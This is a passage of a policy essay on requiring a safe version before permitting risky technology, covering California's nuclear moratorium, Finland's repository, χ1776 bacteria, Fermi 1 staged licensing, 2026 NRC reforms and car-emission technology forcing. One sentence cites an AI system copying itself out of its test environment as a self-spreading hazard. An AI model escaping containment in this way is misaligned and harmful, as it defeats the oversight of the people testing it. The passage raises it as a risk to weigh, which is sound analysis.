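The NRC had been too confident. In 1984 it expected a repository to open by about 2009, and in 1990 by 2025. In 2010 it said only that one would be available when necessary. In 2012 a court ordered the NRC to consider what would happen if no repository ever opened, and it issued no final reactor licences during the roughly two years this took. It concluded that operators could store the fuel above ground indefinitely, as long as someone kept maintaining the site and replacing the containers.

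Supporters of the federal approach can fairly point out that American reactors have produced electricity for decades, and that their spent fuel has done little harm to the public while stored in pools and casks. The objection is that storage depends on people looking after the fuel for as long as it remains dangerous, which is far longer than any government has lasted.

In 1982 Congress made the federal government responsible for disposing of spent fuel and set 1998 as the deadline to start collecting it. Congress later chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the site. *AB 2647* (2026), by the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications, lists the project's problems, including legal and technical challenges, poor management, licensing delays and rising costs. Nevada also fought the project, and federal funding for it ended around 2011. Neither the Energy Commission nor the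 NRC has found that a demonstrated disposal technology exists.

### The 2026 attempt to exempt new reactors

In 2026 Lisa Calderon, a member of the California Assembly, introduced AB 2647, a bill to exempt reactors with NRC-licensed designs from the moratorium. Days before its first committee hearing in April, the bill was changed to call for a study instead. Davis Vanguard's *Environmental Groups Celebrate Defeat of AB 2647* (2026) reported that the Sierra Club and other opponents wanted the state to invest in renewable energy, geothermal power and batteries. Haakon Williams, head of the Committee to Bridge the Gap, which campaigns on nuclear issues, said that the moratorium could end once there was a way to dispose of the waste, but that the country was hardly any closer to one than in 1976.

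The Governor of California announced on September 30 that he had signed the study version of the bill (*Governor Newsom signs legislation to accelerate California's fusion industry*, 2026). The Energy Commission must now assess whether new reactors could help California reach its goal of carbon-free electricity by 2045. The April version, summarised in the California Assembly Committee on Utilities and Energy's *AB 2647* (2026), also required the commission to recommend changes to state law, including to the moratorium.

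A study is useful even without an exemption, because the moratorium had also discouraged the state from looking into new nuclear plants. According to Calderon, state agencies left them out of their 2021 models of a carbon-free grid because the moratorium prohibited them. The Independent Institute's *Ensuring Power Reliability in California* (2026) goes further than the new law and argues for repealing the moratorium.

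Calderon's original exemption would have replaced a test of waste disposal with a test of reactor safety. A federal design licence shows that the NRC considers the reactor safe to run, not that anyone can dispose of its waste. California had refused to make this trade before. The Los Angeles Times' *PUC Chief Puts Gas-Cooled Reactors on the Back Burner* reported that in 1988 the head of the state's utilities commission accepted that gas-cooled reactors might be easier to license and build, but said they too would have to wait for a permanent waste solution. More generally, a weakness of safe-version conditions is that the law names one hazard and gives a developer no credit for reducing the others, even if they matter more.

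### Whether Finland's repository would count

Finland has come closest to providing the example California asks for. Its government approved a repository at Olkiluoto in principle in 2001 and licensed construction in 2015. Posiva, owned by Finland's nuclear operators, based the design largely on Sweden's KBS-3. The company applied for an operating licence at the end of 2021 and began a trial run with dummy fuel in 2024.

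Finland's repository would easily meet the definition that the industry proposed in 1977, and arguably would have met it before digging began. Rae would surely have accepted the repository too. Under a stricter standard that required evidence that the canisters will last for 100,000 years, no repository could qualify in time to be useful. The sensible position is probably in between. Finland will have demonstrated the engineering once it is routinely burying real fuel, but the long-term safety will still rest on analysis.

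That wouldn't be enough to lift the moratorium, however, because California's law requires federal approval. The law doesn't say that the demonstration must take place in the United States, but the NRC normally rules on applications to build a particular facility, and nobody has applied to build a Finnish-style repository there. The United States has buried plutonium-contaminated military waste in a deep salt formation in New Mexico since 1999, but that site doesn't take high-level waste.

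The law's economic purpose, which the Supreme Court accepted, also matters here. Finland doesn't take foreign nuclear waste, so California's spent fuel couldn't go to its repository. The Energy Commission could reasonably agree that the technology works and still conclude that a new reactor in California would face the same uncertain costs as before.

### Genetic engineering and the weakened bacterium

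In the early 1970s biologists learned to take DNA from one organism and insert it into another, usually the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Some worried that a bacterium carrying, say, genes from a tumour virus might escape and settle in people's intestines. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and experiments that inserted DNA from animal viruses. No law backed the request, but scientists seem to have respected it.

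About 140 of them met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, to decide what to do next. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched the risk. Some precautions were physical, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, and others were biological. Sydney Brenner, a British molecular biologist, argued for using a safe version of the bacteria, too weak to survive outside a laboratory, so that an escape wouldn't matter much.

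The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American biomedical research, turned the idea into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines bound only the researchers and institutions that NIH funded. They banned a few experiments outright and let many low-risk ones go ahead with an ordinary laboratory strain called K-12. A middle group, including most experiments that put mammalian DNA into bacteria, needed a certified weakened strain, so these experiments could not go ahead until a safe version existed.

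To qualify, a strain had to be so weak that no more than one cell in 100 million could maintain the inserted DNA outside the laboratory. A millilitre of dense culture may contain a billion bacteria, so if a researcher spilled that much, at most about ten cells should be able to pass on the new genes.

Some people at Asilomar thought such a strain would take weeks to make. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama in Birmingham, found it much harder. His group disabled a gene that *E. coli* needs to make diaminopimelic acid, a component of its cell wall. Without the acid, which the human gut shouldn't supply, the cells ought to burst as they grow. But some survived by producing a sticky coating that held them together, so the group had to remove the genes for the coating too. The group also made the strain dependent on a building block of DNA and sensitive to bile and ultraviolet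 light.

Curtiss named the result χ1776 (chi 1776) after the American bicentennial, and the NIH certified it about two years after Asilomar. Researchers found it awkward to use because it grew slowly and died easily.

The wait caused some strain between competing laboratories. The NIH also had to certify plasmids, the small loops of DNA that carry a new gene into the bacterium. In early 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, which was trying to be the first to clone the rat insulin gene, used a plasmid before the NIH had certified it. The team later said it had destroyed those clones and repeated the work with an approved plasmid.

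By then many scientists were coming to think the original fears were exaggerated. At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, specialists in infectious disease concluded that K-12 was so poorly suited to life in the gut that inserting new genes was very unlikely to turn it into an epidemic germ. NIH researchers tested one of the feared scenarios by inserting the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice and other rodents, into *E. coli* and giving the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. The NIH relaxed its guidelines from 1979, and within a few years most experiments with K-12 needed only ordinary laboratory precautions.

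χ1776 worked, but it soon became mostly unnecessary because the ordinary version turned out to be safe enough. The main benefit of the condition may have been that it gave scientists time to test the hazard. Critics objected that molecular biologists had too much influence over rules for their own work, and that one experiment with one virus couldn't settle the question for every gene. Both points were reasonable at the time. No known epidemic has come from decades of these experiments, which suggests that the NIH was right to relax the rules, though it could hardly have been sure in 1979.

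### Why the waits were so different

One explanation is that a safe-version condition works when whoever wants permission also has the duty and the means to develop the safe version.

| | Sweden | California | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wanted permission? | Reactor owners | Electric utilities | Biologists |
| Who could develop the safe version? | The same owners, through KBS | Mainly the federal government | Other biologists in the same field |
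| What counted as proof? | A detailed plan and suitable rock | A demonstrated technology with federal approval | Laboratory tests of an actual strain |
| How long was the wait? | About three years | Fifty years so far | About two years |

The pattern fits both cases, but the part about duty needs some adjusting. Swedish reactor owners had no legal duty to develop a disposal method when they set up KBS. They did it because their reactors were about to stand idle and they could afford to hire the geologists. Nobody obliged Curtiss to build χ1776 either. Having a motive and the means seems to have been enough to get permission.

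The duty became important once the Swedish reactors were running, because their owners no longer needed a repository in order to sell electricity. Without the laws of 1981 and 1984, they might well have stopped at a plan. In the United States the federal government has the duty, but it missed its deadline and has paid utilities billions of dollars in damages without building a repository. The government doesn't need permission to run a reactor, so California's refusal puts little pressure on it. Proposals to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe would also have to specify who must make it safe.

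The standard of proof may explain even more of the difference. Ringhals 3 would still lack permission if Sweden had insisted on a working repository, and the industry could probably have satisfied California by the early 1980s if the state had accepted a detailed plan and rock that looked suitable. Proof was easiest for the biologists, who could put χ1776 in a dish without diaminopimelic acid and count the surviving bacteria.

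Switzerland's experience suggests that an industry with the duty and the means can produce a convincing plan within several years, but that a finished repository can take decades anyway. In 1978 the Swiss made permission for nuclear power depend on a guarantee of safe disposal, and the companies that produced the waste were responsible for finding a solution. Their joint organisation, Nagra, submitted a plan in 1985, and the reactors kept running. But when the Swedish National Council for Nuclear Waste visited in 2016, it found the Swiss still choosing a site.

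The difference between California and Sweden has more to do with the wording of their laws than with the motives behind them. California's condition may never have been meant to be met. Some of its supporters surely wanted a ban, and many opponents of AB 2647 also object to the cost of reactors and the risk of accidents, so they would probably still oppose new ones after a repository opened. But Fälldin wanted to stop nuclear power too, and the law he hoped would do it ended up letting the reactors start. Swedish owners could gather the evidence themselves and present it to their own government, which changed twice in the meantime, whereas a Californian utility needs a finding from a federal agency that may have no reason to make one.

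It is also possible that hardly anyone in California wanted to build a reactor. American utilities ordered no new ones for about three decades after 1978, even in states that had no moratorium. Construction had become slow and very expensive, and it still is. Opponents of AB 2647 cite the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which cost more than $30 billion. With few applicants, legislators faced little pressure to change the law, and the federal government faced little pressure to approve a technology.

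Sweden had four finished reactors, and the industry lost money every month they stood idle. This financial pressure helps explain why KBS worked so fast, but it also fell on the officials who had to judge the evidence. The inspectorate accepted the Sternö rock although most of its own geologists had doubts, and SKB eventually chose to build its repository elsewhere.

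## Permission to build before safety has been shown

A requirement to show a safe version first can block the work needed to meet it. Engineers can learn a lot about a new machine from calculations and laboratory tests, but some faults appear only once they build and run it. If the law forbids building until all the evidence is in, engineers can't gather the evidence that comes from running the machine.

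EBR-I, a small government reactor in Idaho, is a good example. By 1955 its physicists had found signs that in some conditions the chain reaction sped up as the core got hotter, whereas in a safe reactor it should slow down. To investigate, they raised the power on November 29 while cutting the flow of coolant, knowing that the fuel might melt. The operator misunderstood the signal to shut down and used the slower of two methods, and part of the core melted. The incident took two seconds, according to *Controlling the Atom*, an official history of early American nuclear regulation. Analysts later traced the surge in power to fuel rods that had bent in the heat, which designers of bigger reactors needed to know.

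Staged permission allows regulators to get this kind of evidence while still requiring proof of safety, because full proof is due only before operation. The United States adopted this system for nuclear power in the 1950s, and the Supreme Court ruled on it in a case about a much larger reactor of the same general type as EBR-I.

### A breeder reactor near two cities

Less than six weeks after the melt in Idaho, the Power Reactor Development Company (PRDC) applied to build a reactor on the shore of Lake Erie, about 30 miles from both Detroit and Toledo. About two million people lived within 30 miles of the site. The company's members were 14 electric utilities and 7 equipment manufacturers.

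The reactor, later named Fermi 1, was a fast breeder. Most power reactors use water to slow the neutrons that split uranium atoms. A fast breeder leaves them fast, and some of them turn ordinary uranium into plutonium, which can also serve as fuel. PRDC expected the reactor to produce about 1.2 times as much fuel as it consumed. Its heat would be carried away by liquid sodium, which can burn or explode if it touches air or water.

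The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and licensed nuclear power, asked a committee of outside experts for advice. The experts had warned in 1955 that PRDC's safety calculations needed to be confirmed by experiment before anyone ran such a reactor so close to a populated area. In June 1956 they reported that they didn't have enough information to assure the AEC that the reactor could run there without endangering the public, though they hadn't found that it was unsafe. The Supreme Court later called their report "at best noncommittal". A second experimental breeder in Idaho might have answered some of their questions, but the government didn't plan to start it until 1959.

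The AEC issued a provisional construction permit that August, without a public hearing. Three labor unions, including the United Automobile Workers, objected.

Under the AEC's rules, PRDC needed one safety finding to build and another to operate. To grant the construction permit, the AEC needed enough information to be reasonably sure that a reactor of this "general type" could run at the site without undue risk. To grant the operating licence, it had to be reasonably sure that the final design wouldn't endanger the public. After long hearings, the AEC confirmed the permit in 1959. It admitted that nobody had positively established that such a reactor could run without a credible chance of releasing significant amounts of radioactive material. But it expected experiments elsewhere to settle the question before PRDC finished building, and it thought that doing the research during construction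 would save several years.

### Whether $44 million would decide the matter

The unions won in the appeals court by two votes to one. Edgerton (1960), in *International Union of Electrical, Radio and Machine Workers v. United States*, held that the AEC had to be as sure about safety before construction as before operation. PRDC expected to spend about $44 million, and Edgerton wrote that once it had, the pressure to let the reactor run "will be great and may be irresistible". He also thought that Congress wouldn't have wanted a reactor near so many people without compelling reasons.

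Warren Burger, a future Chief Justice, dissented. He accepted that a large investment might subtly influence a licensing decision in a mature commercial industry, but he rejected that concern here because the companies were rich and knew they were gambling on an experiment. He pointed out that they might end up owning something useless that had cost them $50 million.

The Supreme Court sided with the AEC by seven to two in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union of Electrical, Radio and Machine Workers* (1961). Justice William Brennan, writing for the majority, relied partly on the wording of the law, which provided for a construction permit first and an operating licence later. The AEC had followed the same procedure for all nine of its provisional permits for experimental power reactors, and the congressional committee that supervised it had never suggested a change. Industry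 witnesses had complained to Congress in 1954 that a company could build a reactor and then be unable to get a licence, but Congress did not change that part of the bill.

Brennan also argued on practical grounds that reactor technology was changing fast and that problems that seemed insuperable might soon be solved, "perhaps in the very process of construction itself". If developers had to give final proof of safety at the start, they could rely only on what engineers knew when they applied.

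Justice William O. Douglas, joined by Hugo Black, read the law the other way, but only his practical argument still matters. He wrote that once a company has spent millions, the momentum is on its side and no longer on the public's. This momentum comes partly from the wish to save the investment and partly from the regulator, since "No agency wants to be the architect of a 'white elephant.'" An agency that refuses to let a finished plant operate also admits that it probably shouldn't have allowed construction.

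The majority replied that PRDC was building at its own risk and that the AEC had no authority to consider the investment when it ruled on the operating licence. The experts would have to report publicly before that ruling, and the unions could demand a hearing and go back to court. The reactor could reach full power only in steps, with a public hearing at each one.

This answers the legal question better than the practical one. Douglas worried about what officials would do under pressure, and a rule against weighing the investment is hard to enforce because an official who gives in can describe doubtful evidence as good enough. Brennan wrote that the Court couldn't assume the AEC would exceed its powers, which is a normal presumption for a court but isn't evidence that the AEC would resist that pressure.

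The own-risk argument also depends on companies believing that the regulator might refuse. Suppose a plant costs $44 million to build and would bring in $60 million if it ran. If the company would recover nothing after a refusal, it should build only if it thinks its chance of a licence is above about 73%. If it thinks the regulator never refuses a finished plant, it should build even if it has serious doubts about the evidence.

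Later cases partly support both sides. In 1982 the NRC, which had taken over licensing from the AEC, stopped safety-related construction at the Zimmer plant in Ohio. Its owners described the plant as about 97% complete, and they eventually converted it to burn coal. In January 1984 an NRC licensing board refused an operating licence for the nearly finished Byron plant in Illinois because it lacked confidence in the contractors' quality control. But an appeal board ordered more hearings, and Byron received its licence before the end of the year. A large investment evidently doesn't guarantee a licence, although regulators seem to refuse a finished reactor outright very rarely.

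### The fuel melt at Fermi 1

PRDC started Fermi 1's chain reaction in August 1963 and kept the reactor at very low power for more than two years. In 1964, the AEC's safety experts approved operation at up to 200 megawatts of heat. PRDC began raising the power in December 1965, after it received its high-power licence.

Lochbaum (2016) describes the accident in *Nuclear Plant Accidents*. In June 1966 instruments showed that sodium was leaving one fuel element 20 to 25% hotter than the others. In August, at half power, the difference was 40 to 47%. The staff suspected faulty instruments, moved four fuel elements to check, and restarted the reactor on October 4. The next afternoon, at about 15% power, radiation alarms went off and the building's vents closed automatically. The operators shut the reactor down, but two fuel elements had already partly melted.

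The cause was a safety feature added late in the design. Someone had worried that if the core melted, the fuel might collect at the bottom of the vessel and restart the chain reaction. Engineers added metal guides to spread the fuel out and covered them with zirconium plates to protect them from the heat. Two of the plates came loose, and the flowing sodium carried them up against the core, where they blocked the coolant.

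The NRC's *Fermi*, a summary of the site's history, reports no abnormal releases to the environment. PRDC took three years and nine months to find the cause, clean up and restart. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which had hesitated in 1956, supported the restart in its *Report on Enrico Fermi 1* (1969), after PRDC had fitted guards to keep debris from blocking the coolant again. PRDC decided in 1972 to close the reactor permanently.

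The accident at Fermi 1 became famous through John Fuller's 1975 book *We Almost Lost Detroit*. The Los Angeles Times' *50 years after 'we almost lost Detroit'* (2016) treats the loose plates as evidence of how haphazard nuclear plant engineering could be. That criticism seems fair, but the book's title overstates the evidence, since the accident was serious but caused no known harm to Detroit.

The accident doesn't show that Douglas was right about momentum. The AEC's experts had approved high-power operation, so there was a technical case for the licence, and nothing about the loose plates suggests that anyone had ignored a known danger to protect the investment. A stricter finding in 1956 probably wouldn't have prevented the accident either, because the guides were added late. But the accident does weaken Brennan's hope that engineers would solve problems during construction, since the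 guides were an attempt to solve one and ended up causing fuel to melt.

The more useful lesson is probably about location. During the hearings, opponents urged PRDC to build a prototype somewhere remote first, and the AEC answered that nobody had shown this was necessary. Chet Holifield, a Democratic congressman, wanted the government to build early reactors at its own isolated sites for much the same reason. A prototype with the same guides might well have failed in the same way, but with far fewer people nearby. Building one first would also have cost more and delayed the main reactor by years.

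### Deciding before construction

Two-step licensing also had a drawback for companies, because opponents could reopen arguments about a plant after its owner had paid for it. In 1989 the NRC added another route, Part 52, which combines the construction permit and the operating licence. It also lets a manufacturer have a standard design certified before anyone orders a plant. Under Part 52, the NRC settles most safety questions before construction, then checks that the finished plant meets criteria written into the licence before the owner loads fuel.

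This is close to what Douglas wanted, though the industry liked it because it made licensing more predictable. It suits designs that engineers already understand well. The NRC first certified the AP1000, the reactor at the Vogtle plant, in 2006, twelve years before one ran anywhere. The AP1000 is water-cooled, and the industry had decades of experience with water-cooled reactors. For less familiar safety features, the NRC can accept analysis and smaller tests, or an applicant can build a prototype. The NRC may set extra limits on where the prototype is built and how it operates.

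Developers of unusual reactors can still get a construction permit first and an operating license later. TerraPower chose that route in 2024 when it applied to build a sodium-cooled fast reactor in Wyoming.

None of these routes requires a new reactor to be safer than the old ones. In a 2008 policy statement, the NRC said it expected advanced reactors to have larger safety margins, or to use simpler or passive safety features, such as cooling that works without pumps. But the minimum it expected was the same protection it required of existing reactors. Improving on the old designs is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for getting permission. This is sensible if existing reactors are safe enough, and it avoids blocking a reactor that is equally safe but cheaper. The objection is that adding safety costs least in a new design, and that developers have little reason to pay for it if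 the NRC only expects it.

### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

On May 23, 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations, decide on new reactors within 18 months, and create a faster route for designs that the Department of Energy or the military had already tested (Executive Order 14300). In a companion order, he told the Department of Energy to get at least three test reactors to criticality, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself, by July 4, 2026.

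The NRC had already been working on another route, Part 53, because Congress had asked in 2019 for rules that suited more than large water-cooled reactors (Orrick, *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors*, 2026). Part 53 took effect in April 2026 and is optional. Campbell's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) notes that it gives a central role to probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely each chain of failures is and how much harm would follow. Applicants propose their own risk measures and targets. This gives developers of novel designs more freedom, but those designs have the least operating experience from which to estimate the probabilities. An assessment can also miss failures that nobody has thought of, and one for Fermi 1 could have missed the loose plates for that reason.

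The Energy Department beat its deadline. Four reactors reached criticality between June 4 and July 4, and a fifth, in Texas, followed in August. None needed an NRC licence, because the department authorised them itself, and its own staff reviewed whether they were ready to start.

The Department of Energy (2026) announced that the first test, of a small reactor called Mark-0, "confirms that the reactor can operate safely". That claim is too strong, because this was a zero-power test, in which the chain reaction runs but produces almost no heat. Fermi 1 ran at very low power for more than two years, and its fuel melted only after PRDC began raising the power, since blocked coolant does little damage to fuel that is barely warm. Valar Atomics, which built the second reactor, was more careful, saying in POWER's *Valar Atomic's Ward 250 Becomes Second Reactor to Go Critical* (2026) that criticality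 "proves the physics; power operations prove the engineering".

The pilot also makes one agency responsible for both promoting and approving reactors again. Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because it did both jobs, and gave licensing to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Energy Department inherited much of the rest. The presidential deadline gave its officials a reason to approve the reactors even though the sums involved were small, so momentum toward approval can come from sources other than money.

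The NRC still has to license commercial versions. Under a rule it finalised in October 2026, applicants can reuse data from the government's test reactors, but they must identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety (ExecutiveGov, *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*). On paper, this is how staged permission should work. Critics feared that the NRC would end up relying on the other agencies' judgment, but the NRC said it would still review every application independently.

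Whether it can do so depends on its staff. NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had lost its most senior and experienced people, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*. The White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more jobs. A second October rule limits contested hearings to between 6 and 18 months and lets them begin before the staff finishes its technical review. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026) reports that in November the NRC narrowed the role of its safety advisory committee, whose doubts about Fermi 1 started the dispute in 1956. Each change may save time without lowering the formal standard, but Brennan relied on expert review and public hearings when he answered Douglas.

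### When staged permission is sound

Staged permission makes sense only if people can tolerate a failed test. A small reactor can do much less damage than a large one. In 1956 Willard Libby, an AEC commissioner, estimated the property damage if a reactor released all its radioactive material after 100 days at full power. His estimate was $5 million to $24 million for a reactor producing 10 megawatts of heat, and $50 million to $200 million for one ten times as large. Valar's reactor was due to begin power tests at 0.1 megawatts, a two-thousandth of Fermi 1's limit. Distance and strong containment also limit the damage, but they help less with a hazard that can spread by itself, such as a germ or an AI system that can copy itself out of its test environment.

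The regulator must also be able to refuse at the end. This is easier if it writes the criteria before construction starts, has no duty to promote the technology, and employs people who can challenge the developer's evidence. The developer should also be able to afford a refusal. Burger's argument was reasonable for PRDC, because $44 million divided among 21 members is only about $2 million each. It would be much weaker for a plant like Vogtle, which cost more than $30 billion. That is a good reason to settle more safety questions before construction as projects get larger.

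Finally, each step has to produce evidence about the next one, and somebody has to act on it. EBR-I met this condition, because the melt showed how the fuel behaved in a reactor of that type. At Fermi 1, the steps produced the right evidence, two sets of high temperature readings, but the staff raised the power again before explaining them. A better rule would have required them to explain the readings first. For some hazards, such as buried nuclear waste, even careful steps show little about the long term.

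## Standards that force safer designs, and safer substitutes

Staged permission suits a new plant, which can't hurt anyone until it is built. It is less useful for a product that millions of people already own, such as the American car in 1970. There, a state can use a technology-forcing standard, which sets a limit that no current design can meet and gives every manufacturer a deadline for meeting it. The old design stays on sale in the meantime. If no design meets the limit by the deadline, the state has to stop sales or else weaken or delay the standard.

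The National Academies' *Co-evolution of Technology and Emissions Standards* defines the term a little more narrowly, as covering technology that has worked in an experiment or a pilot project but isn't ready for wide commercial use. Much of the argument over these rules is about how developed the technology must be.

### The 90% cuts in car emissions

American regulators started with the opposite policy. In the 1950s, Los Angeles County supervisor Kenneth Hahn wanted to require pollution controls on cars, but the county's lawyers told him he couldn't until a satisfactory device was on the market. That gave carmakers little reason to perfect one. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest manufacturers for conspiring to delay emission controls, and they settled without admitting it.

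Congress changed the policy in the Clean Air Act Amendments of December 1970. Carmakers had to cut hydrocarbons (mostly unburned fuel) and carbon monoxide by at least 90% from 1970 levels by the 1975 model year, and nitrogen oxides by 90% from 1971 levels by 1976. Cars already had some controls in 1970, so the hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide limits were about 95% below an uncontrolled car's emissions. Carmakers could use any technology, but it wasn't clear which one would work. Senator Edmund Muskie, the main sponsor, accepted that industries might be "asked to do what seems to be impossible at the present time".

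Congress did let the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) postpone the 1975 limits by a year if this was essential to the public interest and the manufacturer had tried in good faith to meet them. The manufacturer also had to establish that the technology wasn't available, and a study by the National Academy of Sciences must not have indicated otherwise. So the burden of proof fell largely on the company that wanted more time.

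Five companies applied for a delay in the spring of 1972. The EPA had results from 500 test vehicles, and only one met both limits. None had run the full 50,000 miles over which a car had to comply. William Ruckelshaus, the EPA's administrator, refused the delay anyway because he predicted that the companies could succeed by 1975. His staff had estimated each car's emissions at 50,000 miles by multiplying its emissions at 4,000 miles by a "deterioration factor".

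The choice of factor could decide whether a car passed. For Ford's hydrocarbon emissions, the EPA used an average factor of 0.8, which implied that the cars would get cleaner with age. The factor was this low partly because the EPA assumed owners would replace a worn-out part once. The National Academy of Sciences used 2.5. A car that emitted 0.3 grams per mile at 4,000 miles would pass under the EPA's factor, with 0.24 grams per mile at 50,000 miles against a limit of 0.41, but fail under the Academy's, with 0.75.

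The companies went to court, and in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973) the D.C. Circuit sent the decision back to the EPA. The judges rejected the argument that only technology that existed at the time of the application counted, since engineers could keep improving it before production began. But because the EPA was using a prediction to overrule actual test results, it had to show that its method was reliable, and it hadn't.

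The judges also compared the two mistakes the EPA could make. An unnecessary delay would make the air only slightly dirtier, because 1974 models already had to emit 80% less hydrocarbon and 69% less carbon monoxide than uncontrolled cars. If the EPA refused a delay and the technology then failed, the law would in theory let the agency shut down an industry on which about one in seven American jobs depended. Nobody expected it to do that, and it would probably relax the limits at the last minute instead.

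A late change like that would hurt the company that had tried hardest. Ford appeared to be ahead of General Motors, and the cleaner cars were likely to accelerate worse and use more fuel. If Ford equipped its factories to build them and the EPA then gave in, General Motors could sell cars that drove better. This is a serious weakness of technology forcing. Companies may not believe a threat too drastic to carry out, and a company that does can end up worse off.

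In April 1973 Ruckelshaus granted the extra year but set interim limits, which were moderate for most of the country and much stricter for California, which accounted for about a tenth of new car sales (Senate Committee on Public Works, *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension*, 1973). He expected the Californian limits to require catalytic converters, which pass exhaust over small amounts of metals such as platinum to burn off hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide. Manufacturers could then find production problems on a tenth of their cars before they had to fit converters to all of them.

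The converters spread faster than he had planned. About 81% of new American cars had them in 1975, up from none in 1974, although he had thought most models outside California could do without them. One reason was that engineers could again tune engines for better fuel economy, because the converter cleaned the exhaust.

The remaining deadlines slipped several times. President Ford, in a statement kept by the Ford Library, cited possible health hazards from the new devices. *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2007) reports that Congress moved the hydrocarbon limit to 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit to 1981, and relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile. Most new cars in 1981 had a "three-way" converter that reduced all three pollutants. In 1990 Congress required a further 60% cut in nitrogen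 oxides by 1994, which restored the 0.4 limit eighteen years after its original deadline.

Even so, the policy seems to have worked. According to Resilience's *How California's war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules* (2026), today's cars are 99% cleaner than those of 1970. Lee and colleagues examined emission-control patents from 1970 to 1998 and concluded that the standards had stimulated invention, and that American firms had become more innovative relative to their foreign rivals. However, patents can't show whether the benefits were worth the cost. In their review of the Clean Air Act's first fifty years, Aldy, Auffhammer and colleagues note that nobody has yet rigorously evaluated the Act's specific technology requirements.

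The same carmakers responded very differently to federal safety rules that began in 1969. The rules were meant to bring in airbags or an equivalent, but after repeated delays and a repeal, airbags became compulsory in all new cars only in the late 1990s. *Experiments in technology forcing* (Gerard and Lave, 2007) compares these rules with the emission limits and argues that the way a government implements such a policy strongly affects what industry develops. General Motors and Ford invested heavily in emission controls, while Chrysler may have held back because it doubted that the government would enforce the law, according to a suggestion in an earlier Gerard and Lave paper that Hudson reports in *Regulator credibility*. Chrysler's doubts were reasonable, given how far the deadlines moved.

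### What industry predicted and what it paid

Companies usually know more than the regulator about what a new limit would cost, and they have a reason to exaggerate it. The best-known example is vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC plastic. In January 1974 the chemical company B. F. Goodrich reported that three workers from its plant in Louisville, Kentucky, had died of angiosarcoma of the liver, a cancer that struck only 20 to 30 Americans a year. The legal limit for the gas in workplace air was then 500 parts per million. The government lowered it to 50 in April. Days later an industry-funded study found the same cancer in mice exposed to 50 parts per million, and in October the government lowered the limit to 1.

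The industry said this was impossible. In March the Manufacturing Chemists' Association had called any limit under 50 parts per million "simply a requirement for liquidation of a major industry" (quoted in the Cry Wolf Project's *Quote*). The government's own consultant thought that PVC plants couldn't get much below 10 to 15 parts per million by engineering alone, and that a limit at the lowest detectable level would raise the price of vinyl chloride by about 70%.

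The manufacturers sued and lost. In *Society of the Plastics Industry v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration* (1975), the Second Circuit held that the government could require technology that didn't exist yet, and suggested that the companies "need more faith in their own technological potentialities". The judges had some grounds for optimism, since Goodrich had already cut average levels at several plants from 35–40 to 12–13 parts per million within months, and some companies were still sending workers inside the reactors to chip off residue when machines or high-pressure water could do it. The rule also allowed respirators wherever engineering didn't bring the level down far enough.

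The main producers complied within about 18 months, mostly by fixing leaks, improving ventilation and automating. A new process for stripping leftover gas out of the plastic also helped, which nobody had foreseen when the government wrote the rule. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995) compared the actual effects of this and other workplace rules with the forecasts.

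| Rule | Forecast cost | Actual cost | Did the industry meet the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinyl chloride, 1974 | About $1 billion in total | $228–278 million | Yes |
| Cotton dust in textile mills, 1978 | $280 million a year | $83 million a year | Yes |
| Lead in recycling smelters, 1978 | About $150 million of investment | At most $20 million | No |

The lead figures show that a low cost does not prove a standard succeeded. The government cut the limit from 200 to 50 micrograms per cubic metre of air and gave smelters five years to comply because it expected them to rebuild with new technology. The only American smelter to adopt one promising process went bankrupt, and another process never reached the market. By 1994 most plants still exceeded even the old limit. They had spent little because they relied on respirators and hygiene, not because the engineering proved cheap.

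The price of lead also fell sharply after 1979, and many small smelters closed. The vinyl chloride producers were large companies in a growing business, and they could see where most of the gas was escaping. A regulator who wants to force a new design should probably ask both whether it is technically possible and whether the firms can afford to develop it.

### When is carbon capture "adequately demonstrated"?

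Congress chose a more cautious test for power plants than for cars. Under section 111 of the Clean Air Act, the EPA bases its limits on the best system of emission reduction that it finds "adequately demonstrated", taking cost into account. The EPA therefore has to justify the technology before it sets a limit, whereas Congress set the limit for cars itself and left the companies to prove that they couldn't meet it. A power plant may use another method if it achieves the same result.

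In the 1970s, federal judges read the phrase to require a system that was reasonably reliable and efficient and not exorbitantly expensive. The system didn't have to be in routine use, because the EPA could consider what it fairly expected of the near future. This standard is much easier to meet than a requirement for a working repository, but harder to meet than a requirement for a convincing plan.

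Carbon capture has been the hardest test of the phrase. Usually, a solvent absorbs carbon dioxide from the exhaust and releases it when heated, and the operator compresses the gas and pipes it underground. In 2024 the EPA required 90% capture by January 1, 2032, from coal plants whose owners planned to run them into 2039 or later, and from new gas plants that would run much of the time. It projected the rule would help cut the sector's carbon pollution to 75% below its 2005 peak and prevent 1,200 premature deaths in 2035 alone, according to KSL's *Trump administration removes climate pollution limits on power plants*.

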